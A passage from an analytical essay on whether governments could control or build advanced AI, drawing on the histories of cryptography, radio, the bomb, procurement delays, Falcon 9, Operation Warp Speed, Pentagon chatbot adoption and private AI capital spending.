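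The Pentagon also weakened its own position, in a sense, by requiring more than one supplier for a part, which is called "second sourcing". This protected it against the failure of a single firm, but Ruttan notes that it also spread knowledge and helped new companies enter the market. A government trying to keep the technology to itself would have limited the number of suppliers.

### Public-key cryptography

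Two people who wanted to exchange coded messages traditionally had to share a secret key beforehand. Public-key cryptography removes that need by giving each person a pair of linked keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the holder of the private key can read it. Strangers can therefore communicate securely, which makes online shopping and banking practical.

Employees of GCHQ, the British agency that intercepts communications, invented public-key cryptography in secret. James Ellis showed in 1970 that it was possible, though his version was too cumbersome to use. According to Bruce Schneier's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, Clifford Cocks described essentially the later RSA method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson followed in 1974 with a method very like the one now named after Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman. GCHQ said nothing in public until 1997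 and, as far as outsiders know, made little use of the idea.

GCHQ had first control of public-key cryptography by any definition, because nobody else knew it existed. That control lasted about six years, until Diffie and Hellman published their own version in 1976. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) soon produced RSA, which companies could build into products. Banks, other businesses and private individuals became the main users. Diffie later accepted that GCHQ had made the discovery in parallel, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*.

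The American NSA then spent two decades trying to regain the control it had lost, according to Jade Leung's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (2019). In 1977 an NSA employee warned a professional body for engineers that papers at its next conference might break federal law, but the conference went ahead. In 1978 the agency tried to classify two patent applications from people outside government, then withdrew both orders after public protests. It had more success when it asked for cooperation. Many academics agreed to submit their papers for voluntary review, and the NSA suggested changes to fewer than a tenth of them. When it demanded that a paper by Ralph Merkle of Xerox be suppressed, a reviewer leaked the paper online and the agency gave up.

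The NSA also tried to influence the products. It insisted that IBM cut the key length by more than half in the algorithm that became the national encryption standard in 1977. A shorter key is easier to break because there are fewer combinations to try. In 1998, a civil liberties group broke the standard with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

The most ambitious attempt was the Clipper chip, which President Bill Clinton approved in April 1993. Companies would build it into telephones and similar devices. It offered stronger encryption than they could otherwise export, but a spare key would let government agencies decrypt the calls. Adoption was voluntary and very low. Of 320 public comments, 318 were negative. Companies expected foreign customers to refuse a product with an American back door, and researchers at AT&T showed that users could easily bypass the spare-key mechanism. The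 Justice Department agreed to buy 9,000 devices to get the market started, but other customers bought fewer than 8,000. By late 1995 most people agreed that Clipper had failed. Industry was just as hostile to a second version, in which private third parties would hold the keys.

US export controls, which required companies to get permission to sell strong encryption abroad, had a similar weakness. In the 1990s, a trade association counted 288 American cryptographic products and 210 foreign ones. Foreign buyers could get encryption without US approval, so the rules mostly cost American firms sales, and the firms eventually got the rules loosened.

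The NSA kept some influence through quiet deals with willing firms, which gave it some of the access that Clipper had failed to provide. Leung cites a Reuters report that the agency agreed to pay the company RSA $10 million to make a weak random-number generator the default in RSA's products.

### What separates the five cases

| Technology | Built by | First used by | Controlled at the start by | State control lasted | Why it ended |
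|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy | US government | US Army | US government | Until 1954 for reactors; continues for weapons | Soviet tests and support for a private power industry |
| Aeroplane | Wright brothers | Wright brothers | Wright brothers | Never began | The Army turned down the 1905 offer |
| Radio | Marconi and other private firms | Shipping companies and navies | Private firms | 1917 to 1920 | The war ended and Congress refused to extend it |
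| Integrated circuits | Texas Instruments and Fairchild | NASA and the US Air Force | The firms | Never began, despite the government's early purchases | Civilian sales soon overtook government purchases |
| Public-key cryptography | GCHQ, then American academics | Mainly businesses and individuals | GCHQ | About six years | Outsiders rediscovered it |

Atomic energy is the only case that depended on a scarce material. A government that owned all the enriched uranium and plutonium could decide who built a reactor, whatever physicists published. It could not control wood and cloth, silicon or a mathematical idea in the same way. Radio was somewhere in between, because a coastal station was too large to hide and the Navy could send people to occupy it.

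*Cost* affects who can build a technology. The bomb was far too expensive for any company with no prospect of selling it, while any able mathematician could have invented public-key cryptography. Money does not guarantee success. The War Department funded Langley's aircraft, which failed to fly. High prices can also give the state a temporary advantage as a buyer, which probably helps explain why only the government bought integrated circuits in 1962.

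*Secrecy* did not last long in either case that relied on it. The Soviet Union had a bomb four years after Hiroshima, and Diffie and Hellman published six years after Ellis's first paper. Secrecy also made it hard for GCHQ to build an industry around an invention it would not acknowledge.

War let the US government take control of both radio and atomic energy. Congress returned radio to private owners after the First World War, but in 1946, after the Second, it passed a law to keep atomic energy in state hands. Congress feared the bomb in a way it had not feared radio. Radio also had owners who wanted their property back and thousands of amateurs who wanted to use it, while there was no private atomic industry then to oppose state control.

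This is one reason the size of the civilian market matters so much. Customers and companies lobby against state control, and their spending makes the state's purchases less important. Even atomic energy fits this pattern. The government loosened its control of reactors once companies wanted to sell electricity from them, but kept control of weapons, which had no civilian market.

These explanations are hard to separate with only five cases. Atomic energy had a scarce material, an enormous cost, strict secrecy, a world war and no civilian market all at once, so the bomb fits the view that any one of them was decisive.

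### Testing the pattern on other technologies

The internet is a useful test case because the state built it but had no scarce material to guard. The Pentagon's research agency paid for ARPANET, directed the work and demonstrated the network in public in 1972. Ruttan thinks that no other organisation was prepared to support it on the necessary scale. But the military split off its own network after 1982, and by the mid-1990s the government had handed most of the rest to private operators. The state gave up control without anyone seizing the network or rediscovering the technology. The Pentagon had its own secure network and apparently had little reason to own the others.

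Leung compared cryptography with space technology since 1957 and with biotechnology. In her model, the state is at first the main source of research money, but companies gradually replace it and become better at innovation. The state then depends on companies for the best technology while trying harder to stop them from selling it abroad. Money and expertise shifted towards companies in roughly this way in all three cases.

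Space technology fitted the model worst, and Leung's explanation supports the point about markets. Aerospace firms could rarely survive without government contracts, and in 2019 this was still true of newer companies such as SpaceX. The state therefore kept much more power over them than over encryption companies, which earned only a minor part of their revenue from government. The government gained less lasting power from being the only customer for integrated circuits, because that period was so short.

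Public money paid for much of the early research in biotechnology, but with few conditions, and private investment took over after 1980. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the US government became much more concerned with security and wanted companies to develop defences against biological weapons. Many preferred not to, because a government contract looked like a poor use of their time. Successful biotechnology firms earned an average return of 28 per cent in 2002, against 9.6 per cent for large defence contractors.

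Leung also distinguishes technologies that began in defence from those that began with civilian researchers. She says that three cases are too few to test whether the state keeps more control over the first kind, as one might expect. But the government lost control of cryptography even though it had been almost entirely a government field before the 1970s.

Ruttan argues that military research and purchasing were a major force behind six general-purpose technologies: aircraft, nuclear power, computers, semiconductors, the internet and space technology. He gives electric power, which began entirely in the private sector, as a counterexample. His argument is about who paid for the development and bought the early products. By that standard, integrated circuits are one of the military's great successes, even though it never controlled them. His evidence fits the view that the state is often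 an indispensable early customer, but it bears much less on whether the state makes the decisions.

Some of the history is also rather imprecise. Ruttan writes that military demand dominated semiconductors well into the 1970s, which is hard to reconcile with a federal share of 37 per cent for integrated circuits in 1968. *Review article*, in the *Economics of Peace and Security Journal*, calls the research behind his book too casual to support its conclusions and points out that it covers only the United States after the Second World War.

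### Has military influence declined?

Ruttan concluded that defence purchasing was unlikely to produce revolutionary technologies again without a major war. By the turn of the century, US defence procurement had fallen in absolute terms to less than half its 1985 peak. The Pentagon had stopped trying to maintain competition between its suppliers, and mergers reduced the number of contractors with sales above $1 billion from fifteen in 1993 to four in 1996. Defence agencies had also turned towards short-term tactical needs, which left less room for projects that might take twenty years.

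Leung describes the same change from the companies' side. State laboratories and nationally rooted firms used to drive strategic technology, but global corporations with customers in many countries now do. These corporations treat the national interest mainly as a secondary goal.

Luise found no obvious downward trend in the share of inventions that the US government controlled first. This is weak evidence against a decline, because her list has so few recent cases that it could easily miss a downward trend. Her count also measures something different from the military's share of the world's technology purchases, which can shrink while the government still takes charge of an occasional invention that frightens it.

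Ruttan was no more optimistic about private companies, which he argued could rarely wait ten or twenty years for a return. He doubted that they would become an important source of new general-purpose technologies over the next several decades without substantial public support. The companies that now lead in AI make this look too pessimistic, but the Pentagon had been funding AI research since the early 1960s, so he could reasonably have claimed that they had that support.

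A state can keep control of a technology even if military funding declines. The Navy took over American radio in 1917 under a presidential order, and the NSA's power over encryption exports came from the law rather than its research budget. Leung predicted in 2019 that the US government would become more willing and more able to control AI, through export controls among other tools, even as companies did more of the innovation. If she is right, the state will depend on AI companies for the technology while restricting them, as it did with encryption.

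## Does bureaucracy limit what governments can build?

Many people doubt that a government could build advanced AI because governments are slow. Even Tomasik, who expected the state to end up in charge, thought most of the US government was bad with computers. A large American weapons programme now takes about 12 years to deliver anything usable. But the same government built the atomic bomb in about three years, so speed depends heavily on which rules officials have to follow, and also on whether they are making something new or buying something that already works.

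### A software purchase, 2022 to 2026

Suppose that in March 2022 the head of an Army truck depot asks for software to read mechanics' repair notes and predict which spare parts will run out. This example uses real rules, but the depot and dates are invented.

The depot first has to list what the software must do and get headquarters to approve the list, which takes until September 2022. The list requires the software to match each note against 6,000 standard fault codes, because that is how such programs work at the time. OpenAI releases ChatGPT two months later, and before long a general language model can read the notes without any codes. The depot could change the list, but nobody does because headquarters would have to approve it again.

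By September the Army has already settled its budget proposal for fiscal 2024, so the depot has to wait for fiscal 2025, which starts on 1 October 2024. Congress misses that date and passes stopgap funding, which generally doesn't allow new projects. The money arrives in March 2025, three years after the request.

Weapons programmes have the same problem on a larger scale. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the Pentagon has to secure long-term money for a weapon before its leaders fully understand what they need. According to Legis1's summary, this gives officials a reason to sign large contracts quickly, before the money goes to another programme.

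The Army then has to hold a competition. It invites bids in late March 2025 and picks a winner on 10 June. A losing company files a protest on 16 June, which automatically halts the work. GAO, which also rules on these disputes, has up to 100 days to decide and rejects the protest on 24 September. The losing company runs the depot's existing system, so the delay gives it three more months of business.

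That autumn, the only Army engineer on the project who understands language models leaves for a private company. Federal law limits most civil servants' salaries to a little under $200,000, and a good AI engineer can earn several times that elsewhere. The replacement and two of the contractor's programmers need security clearances, because the repair records show which units are ready to fight. The clearances come through in April 2026. Such staffing trouble is common. According to MeriTalk's *GAO: DOD Weapons Acquisition Continues to Face Delays* (2026), 33 of the 48 weapons programmes that answered GAO's questions about staffing reported difficulty hiring or keeping people. In the first half of 2025, the Pentagon approved more than 48,000 employees, 6.3 per cent of its workforce, for a resignation scheme.

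The programmers finish in August 2026, after four months of work. But one command owns the parts data, another office runs the network, and a separate team tests new software. Any of them can stop the project, and none will get much credit if it succeeds. The network office requires a thick file of security documents before it grants an "authority to operate". The mechanics finally start using the software in November 2026, four years and eight months after the depot asked for it, and writing it took less than a tenth of that time.

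At a hearing in May 2025, Congressman Don Bacon said that the Pentagon has plenty of people in charge but "too little clarity in who is responsible for what" (Military Times, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, 2026). The armed services began to reform this divided authority in 2025, partly by giving managers responsibility for whole groups of related programmes. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (December 2026) reported that the plans still fell short. The services were reluctant to let these managers make trade-offs themselves, and they struggled to join up the processes of deciding what to buy, finding the money and buying it, which had always been separate.

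Officials also have little to gain from hurrying, because the time saved benefits somebody else. The depot's contracting officer may have to explain herself to investigators if she skips the competition and the software fails. If she follows every rule and the software arrives two years late, the project looks like most others.

Each of these rules has a purpose. Competitions make it harder to give contracts to friends, and clearances keep spies away from the repair records. The law also provides quicker routes for some purchases, but nobody used one for the depot's purchase. In March 2025 the Secretary of Defense told the Pentagon to use a special process for software by default, with shorter requirements documents that officials can revise as they learn.

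### Twelve years for a weapon

GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive programmes, which together will cost more than $2.4 trillion. The auditors put the average time from the start of a major programme to the first usable version at just over 12 years. (Military Times' *Pentagon’s top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026) has the figure wrong in its headline, since 12 years is the whole wait and not the delay.)

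The average combines actual delivery times with forecasts. Forty-three programmes had delivered a first version, after an average of 132 months, or 11 years. Another 17 had not, and expected to take 149 months. GAO leaves out six programmes so delayed that they have no new delivery date, and it expects the average to rise.

GAO mainly blames the practice of fixing a programme's requirements years in advance and then measuring the programme against them. Its clearest software example is OCX, the ground system that was meant to control the newest GPS satellites. The Air Force spent more than 13 years and $7 billion on it. In 2019, GAO found that the programme was not incorporating users' feedback and that the users' list of unresolved problems was growing. In late 2025, the Air Force's head of purchasing recommended cancelling it.

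Fear of failure can keep a failing project running for 13 years, because cancelling it turns a delay into a failure that somebody has to take responsibility for. GAO's *Beyond Business as Usual* (2026) adds that the Pentagon often judges success by how much it has spent rather than by what it has delivered. A late programme with a large budget can look healthy by that standard.

Since 2018 the Pentagon has had a fast track, the "middle tier of acquisition", for weapons that it can prototype or field within five years. But 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 relied on immature technology, and seven of the eight that GAO examined most recently still did. Shelby Oakley, who directs this work at GAO, told Defense News that programmes were using the fast track to develop new technology, when its purpose was to field technology that was nearly ready. By contrast, the F-15EX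 fighter, an updated version of an aircraft that first flew in 1972, reached full production within five years.

This suggests that the fast track would help the Pentagon buy an AI model that already works, but would do much less for a project to invent the next one.

The 12-year average is a limited guide to AI. These programmes include submarines and aircraft carriers, which would take anyone a long time to build, and GAO does not show how quickly a private company would have built them. A fair test would compare two ways of organising the work on the same product.

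### What would Falcon 9 have cost NASA?

The Falcon 9 rocket comes close to such a test. SpaceX developed it with some NASA money but without NASA's usual supervision. NASA's *Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates* (2011) uses a cost model to estimate what the same rocket would have cost under other arrangements.

| | Traditional NASA approach | Commercial approach |
|---|---|---|
| NASA's first estimate | $3,977 million | $1,695 million |
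| NASA's revised estimate | $1,383 million | $443 million |
| What SpaceX spent | – | About $390 million |

The $390 million consists of about $300 million for Falcon 9 and $90 million for Falcon 1, a smaller rocket whose development contributed to Falcon 9. Zapata notes in *An Assessment of Cost Improvements in the NASA COTS/CRS Program* that NASA verified these costs. The usual claim that NASA would have paid ten times as much comes from the first estimate.

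That estimate was badly wrong. NASA staff visited SpaceX and learned that the model had counted some of the rocket's structure as electronics. They also found that SpaceX had reused more of Falcon 1, and bought more parts off the shelf, than they had thought. With these corrections, the estimated cost of the traditional approach was about three and a half times what SpaceX spent.

Even this ratio is hard to interpret. The two revised estimates are $939 million apart. About half of that is the contractor's fee, programme support and a reserve for unexpected problems, all of which the fixed-price estimate leaves out. Much of the rest results from the analysts' assumption that traditional contracts, under which the government pays the company's costs plus a fee, are less efficient. They ran the cost model with no government oversight, stable requirements, an efficient team and lean management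 for a fixed-price contract, and with the opposite for a traditional one.

The low actual cost is the strongest part of the evidence. SpaceX attributed it to having a small workforce and few layers of management, and to doing most of the work itself. It estimated that every dollar it sent to a subcontractor cost three to five dollars, because of the subcontractor's overheads and profit. In an account published by SpaceNews, the company also says it took four years and seven months to get from a blank sheet to the first launch.

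Taxpayers still paid for a lot of this. Between 2006 and 2011, NASA gave SpaceX $396 million towards its rocket and cargo capsule, and the company invested $454 million. NASA also backed a competitor, Rocketplane Kistler, which never got past the early stages. NASA helped to produce a cheap rocket quickly by paying for results and leaving most of the decisions to SpaceX, which meant giving up first control in exchange for speed.

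### The bomb and the vaccine

The Manhattan Project and Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to produce Covid vaccines in 2020, were both fast, and the state kept a much larger role in them. They departed from normal practice in similar ways.

| | Manhattan Project | Operation Warp Speed |
|---|---|---|
| In charge | General Leslie Groves | Moncef Slaoui for the science, General Gustave Perna for supply |
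| Advance money | Congress voted funds, though few members knew their purpose | The government bought doses before the trials had finished |
| Parallel bets | Three ways to enrich uranium, as well as plutonium | Six vaccines, of three types |
| Contractors | DuPont, Union Carbide, Tennessee Eastman and others | Moderna, Pfizer, Johnson & Johnson and others |
| Time taken | 34 months from Groves's appointment to the first test | Seven months from the announcement to the first authorised vaccine |

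Groves took over the Manhattan Project in September 1942. Within days he decided to buy the site at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, for the uranium plants and obtained the power to give the project the highest wartime priority for scarce materials. He could overrule nearly every office that might have delayed him. The truck depot had no such power and needed three years to get its money.

He also paid for factories before anyone knew whether they would work. The project cost about $2 billion by the end of 1945, and most of it went on producing uranium and plutonium. Los Alamos, which designed the bombs, accounted for only about 4 per cent. None of the three enrichment methods worked well enough alone, so engineers ended up using them in sequence, with each plant further enriching the previous one's product. In July 1944 Los Alamos discovered that its design for a plutonium bomb would not work and reorganised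 around a different one. Under ordinary rules, that change would have meant a new requirement and probably a new contract.

The government employed relatively few of the people who worked on the Manhattan Project. DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, Washington, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. The Army had control because General Leslie Groves decided what to build and in what order. The companies supplied the engineers, most of whom already knew how to run a large chemical plant.

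Warp Speed began in May 2020, when a new vaccine normally took about ten years. Companies usually test a vaccine before building the production line, because most candidates fail. Warp Speed removed their financial reasons for waiting by paying them to do both at once. If a vaccine failed, the government would throw away doses it had already bought. Warp Speed kept the main safety test, the final trials, each of which had tens of thousands of volunteers. This suggests that a state project can be fast without being careless.

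Pfizer's vaccine, the first authorised in the United States, shows that such a programme may need little government control. Pfizer took no research money from Warp Speed, although its German partner BioNTech had support from the German government. The US government agreed to buy 100 million doses for $1.95 billion if the vaccine worked. Warp Speed mostly decided which companies to pay, whereas the Army had decided how to make plutonium for the Manhattan Project.

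The Manhattan Project and Operation Warp Speed both built on earlier work. The Manhattan Project could use published physics, and researchers had worked on the vaccine methods for years before the pandemic. Moderna gave its vaccine to the first volunteer in March 2020, two months before Warp Speed began.

### Are these exceptions?

These two cases are famous because they worked, so they cannot show how often emergency programmes succeed. The US government also failed in the same pandemic. In February 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent laboratories a Covid test that it had developed and made itself. Many of the kits gave unreliable results, and the country could do very little testing for several weeks. The threat was real, but the government relied on a single test, and regulations made it hard for other laboratories to use their own until the end of February.

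A smaller software case supports the same conclusion. HealthCare.gov, the federal site for buying health insurance, opened on 1 October 2013 and barely worked. Dozens of contractors had built parts of it, and nobody was clearly in charge of the whole project. After the public embarrassment, the White House appointed Jeffrey Zients to lead the repairs, a kind of appointment officials could have made at the start. By December the site worked for most visitors.

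A threat alone is therefore not enough to speed up a project, though a war isn't strictly necessary. Someone senior has to suspend the ordinary rules, and politicians rarely agree to that without a frightening event. Bureaucracy therefore limits what a government will normally build much more than what it could build. Someone forecasting a state AI project should focus less on the 12-year average than on the chance that a president and Congress will declare an emergency early enough.

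Some obstacles would survive the suspension of every procurement rule. Unlike Groves, a state that started an AI project now would begin behind several private competitors. (The next section examines whether it could catch up.)

### Adopting a technology

A military can benefit from a technology it didn't build, but it has to learn to use it. The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918. Its admirals had made their careers in battleships, and at first they wanted carriers mainly to launch aircraft that would spot targets for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies realised that a carrier could launch attacks of its own, and they overtook Britain.

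Michael Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, uses this case to explain his adoption-capacity theory. According to the theory, how quickly a military innovation spreads depends on how much money and organisational change it takes to adopt.

The financial demands of adopting an innovation depend on what each unit costs and whether civilians also want the technology. Railways spread fast because merchants paid for them, whereas only armed forces wanted stealth aircraft. The organisational demands depend on whether the innovation changes what a force considers its main job or threatens its highest-status members. An innovation that is cheap and easy to fit in should spread quickly to many countries. Carrier fleets are expensive and hard to fit in. The Soviet Union had plenty of money for weapons but failed to master carriers after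 decades of trying.

Horowitz applied the theory to two American projects. Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone video, was easy to accept because it helped analysts without threatening anyone important. The X-47B was a drone that could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier by itself. The military did not fund it beyond the prototype stage, which Horowitz attributes to bureaucratic resistance. If the theory is right, an armed force will take up some uses of AI in months and resist others for years, even if the same AI model could do both.

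He wrote this in 2018 about narrow AI, meaning systems that do one task. He thought AI was more like electricity than like a weapon, but he did not study how armies had adopted electricity.

Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe found in *Engines of Power* (2021) that electricity affected nearly every part of military life, but only after decades, and often indirectly, through the factories that made ordinary weapons. The countries that gained most had a strong civilian electrical industry to draw on. Ding and Dafoe expect AI to follow a similar course.

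The economist Paul David explained the delay in civilian factories in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the old system of shafts and belts, which saved some fuel. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work, which often meant waiting until they needed a new factory. Power stations had opened in the early 1880s, but most American factories did not get these gains until the 1920s.

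### How quickly did the Pentagon adopt chatbots?

The two theories seem to make different predictions about how quickly militaries will adopt commercial language models. Horowitz's theory predicts quick adoption, because a chatbot is cheap and doesn't threaten any officer's command. Ding and Dafoe would expect adoption to take a long time. The Pentagon's experience in 2025 and 2026 offers an early test.

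BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that in 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $800 million to OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic. In December it launched GenAI.mil, a website where more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors could use commercial models. The launch came three years after the public got ChatGPT, although some parts of the military had their own smaller systems in the meantime.

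GenAI.mil had more than a million unique users within two months (MeriTalk, 2026, *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*). In May, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, put the number of AI users across the department at 1.5 million, up from about 80,000 a year earlier (Smith, 2026, *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates*). By July, GenAI.mil alone had almost 1.7 million users (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). In September, a senior official said that more than 2 million people had used it in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). That is up to two-thirds of everyone with access.

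These figures don't all count the same thing. Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, describes the 1.5 million as daily users and dates the 80,000 to the December launch, which doesn't match Michael's account. All the figures also come from officials who want the programme to look successful. Neither problem matters much because the growth is so large.

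Adding more models took longer. When the site opened with Google's Gemini, officials said ChatGPT, Grok and Claude would soon follow. On 9 February 2026 the Pentagon announced that it would add ChatGPT. Staff got access to both ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. A contract dispute kept Claude out. The department needed nearly seven months to put a finished commercial product on a website it already ran, and AI companies often replace their best models in less time. Security paperwork is one known source of delay for new software. Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley: Pentagon Plans to Bring New Models to GenAI.mil*, reports that the Pentagon is testing AI agents that could write some of it.

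This evidence fits Horowitz's theory. The early users mostly wrote memos, made slides and drafted award recommendations, which doesn't threaten fighter pilots' status. A case where AI required the Air Force to buy fewer crewed aircraft would be a harder test of the theory.

The evidence doesn't refute Ding and Dafoe either, because they wrote about military effects, and a count of users measures access. Using a chatbot to write the same memo faster is like putting an electric motor where the steam engine used to be. Erin Dumbacher's *The Path of Most Resistance* (2025) makes a related argument that AGI will have military effects only once somebody connects it to weapons or infrastructure.

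The deeper changes have started in some places. A Pentagon team worked from a tent at Fort Campbell, Kentucky, with officers of the 101st Airborne Division, and built an AI agent that cut one cyber task from 100 hours to 15, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. The team leader advised going where the soldiers are and learning how they work, which is slow to repeat across a force of this size.

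Much of the other work is tedious. The Defense Logistics Agency, which buys the military's supplies, handles about 13 billion transactions. MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026) reports that its staff are still trying to agree on one authoritative source for each kind of data. The agency takes two to five years to buy and deliver some weapon parts, and a better language model won't shorten that wait if the records about the parts contradict one another.

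One good reason to expect AI to spread faster than electricity did is that it needs less new equipment. An army that wanted electric power had to buy generators and lay cables, but 2 million Pentagon staff could start using AI on the computers and network they already had. If AI agents also become good at cleaning up records and redesigning procedures, they will do part of the reorganizing that took factory owners 40 years. One year of data is far too little to show whether AI will spread faster.

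### Slow to notice and slow to regulate

Government inertia makes a successful state AI project less likely, which sometimes reassures people who want AI to stay in private hands. But it also makes governments slower to notice, regulate or take over what companies have built.

A government usually needs someone whose job is to notice important new technology and who has the standing to be heard. A letter from the inventors may not be enough, as the Wright brothers found. A modern official might have to persuade a test office, a budget office and several commands that a new AI model matters, and each can reasonably ask for more evidence. By the time they agree, the company may have released the model and started on the next one.

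The Pentagon has been slow to oversee its own use of AI. In 2022 it chose an office to make sure the military used AI responsibly. By February 2026 the office had filled three of its ten positions for this work, and by April 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan were unfinished, according to a GAO audit reported by Military Times. A council meant to help parts of the department share advice did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials said they had been busy, partly with writing guidance on generative AI. They were unlikely to hire anyone during the office's reorganisation.

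In roughly the same period, the department went from about 80,000 AI users to well over a million. Its leaders had made adoption a priority, and they could announce a new user figure every few months. They had no comparable way to report the accidents that a fully staffed oversight office would have prevented. Bureaucratic inertia slows whatever senior officials aren't pushing, so a government in a hurry may end up with powerful AI and very little supervision of it.

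International rules have been even slower to develop for technologies such as the internet and automation. Dumbacher contrasts these with nuclear and chemical weapons, which states eventually brought under binding treaties. Militaries have used automation since the Second World War, yet no international agreement restricts it. She thinks AGI will probably follow the same pattern as the internet and automation, because its harms are hard to see and governments do not want to give up an advantage.

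A takeover can be much quicker than building or regulating, because a president can order one in a day, as Wilson did with radio. But officials would then have to run what they had taken. An AI laboratory under ordinary federal rules would have to hold a competition for its next order of chips, wait out any bid protest, and cap the pay of researchers with offers from abroad. Within a couple of years, the laboratory might no longer be near the frontier, even though the government had full control of it. To avoid this, the government would need to exempt the laboratory from the rules, as it did for Groves, or leave the company's managers in place and control them from outside.

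## Why do companies lead in AI, and could a state project overtake them?

A state that opened its own frontier laboratory today would have to catch up with several companies. They lead mainly because they spend far more on computers than any government has chosen to, and because most of the people who know how to use those computers for AI work for them. Comparing budgets understates a government's advantages, though, because it can requisition some of what companies have to buy.

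### Research money

In 1964 the US federal government paid for 67 per cent of all research and development (R&D) in the country. By 2022 it paid for 18 per cent and businesses paid for 75 per cent, according to *Long-Term Trends Show Decline in Federally Funded R&D* (2025), from the National Science Foundation's statistics centre (NCSES). Federal R&D funding fell from 1.86 to 0.63 per cent of GDP over the same period. The 2024 estimates in NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* imply a federal share of about 19 per cent.

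Federal R&D funding nearly doubled after inflation between 1964 and 2024, but business funding grew much faster. The government still paid for 34 per cent of research in 2022, according to NCSES. That figure leaves out development, the work of turning research into products, which makes up about two-thirds of all R&D spending.

The US government also gives companies a smaller share of its R&D money than it once did. Companies carried out 57 per cent of federally funded R&D in 1964 and an estimated 19 per cent in 2024, with most of the rest going to universities and the government's own laboratories. A government that funds much of a firm's research can expect some influence over the firm, but few large AI companies depend on federal money for their research.

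### Capital spending

Most of the money in AI now goes on data centres and the chips inside them. After their first-quarter results, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects in 2026. By July the figure had reached $745 billion, according to *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026). *Follow the CAPEX*, by the industry commentator Fitzgerald (2026), collects the companies' own forecasts.

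| Company | Forecast for 2026, made in January ($ billion) | Forecast for 2026, made in October ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 170 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Total | 640 or more | 720–740 |

The total is nearly three times what the four companies spent two years ago, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). It is also about four times all federal R&D spending in 2024, though the two figures measure different things. The companies' figure includes some spending that has little to do with AI. Amazon's cloud business, for example, accounted for only $51 billion of the $79 billion it spent in the third quarter, and the rest went on things like warehouses. Much of the new hardware will also serve customers rather than train new models.

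The companies can keep raising these sums because the computers earn money. Better computers produce better models, which attract customers and investors, who pay for still better computers. A government laboratory would have to ask Congress to fund every larger computer, and the computer would probably earn nothing.

The loop is under some strain. In the first nine months of 2026, the four companies and Oracle put $557 billion into capital projects, more than the $543 billion in cash their businesses generated, according to a Reuters analysis reported in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout*. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* reports that 52 per cent of fund managers in a November survey expected at least one big AI spender to announce a cut within six months. The companies themselves forecast even higher spending in 2027, and Fitzgerald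 thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely. If investors lost patience, the private lead could shrink without any government effort, and public money would buy a lot more computing power.

### An Apollo programme at today's prices

People who call for a state AI project usually compare it with the Manhattan Project or Apollo. Luise's base-rate study uses 0.3 per cent of GDP for these programmes, but both cost more than that at their peak. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), a study for the research group Epoch AI, gives peaks of 0.4 per cent for the Manhattan Project and about 0.8 per cent for Apollo, although the Apollo figure covers all of NASA. Berg and Ho's dollar amounts imply a US GDP of about $30.5 trillion. GDP has grown a little since, which would add a few per cent to the amounts below.

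| | Share of GDP | Amount today | Companies' 2026 plans are larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luise's figure | 0.3% | $92 billion | 8 |
| Manhattan Project at its peak | 0.4% | $122 billion | 6 |
| NASA at the peak of Apollo | 0.8% | $244 billion | 3 |
| Four companies in 2026 | 2.4% | about $730 billion | – |

Amazon alone plans to spend almost as much this year as an Apollo programme would cost at its peak. If a government funded a new Manhattan Project at the same share of the economy as the original, it would therefore spend much less than the companies already do.

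But the state could outspend the companies if politicians were alarmed enough. It might pay far more than it did for the two programmes, which cost only as much as they needed. Spending a tenth of GDP, as in the Covid response, would come to about $3 trillion today, or four times what the companies plan to spend.

### Computing power

The ownership of large AI computers changed very quickly. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, collected data on about 500 machines around the world. They included a machine if it had chips suited to AI and at least 1 per cent of the performance of the leading AI computer of its day. Companies owned less than 40 per cent of the total performance in 2019 and about 80 per cent in 2025. The public share, which includes universities, fell from about 60 per cent to about 15. (Public and private bodies owned the remainder jointly.)

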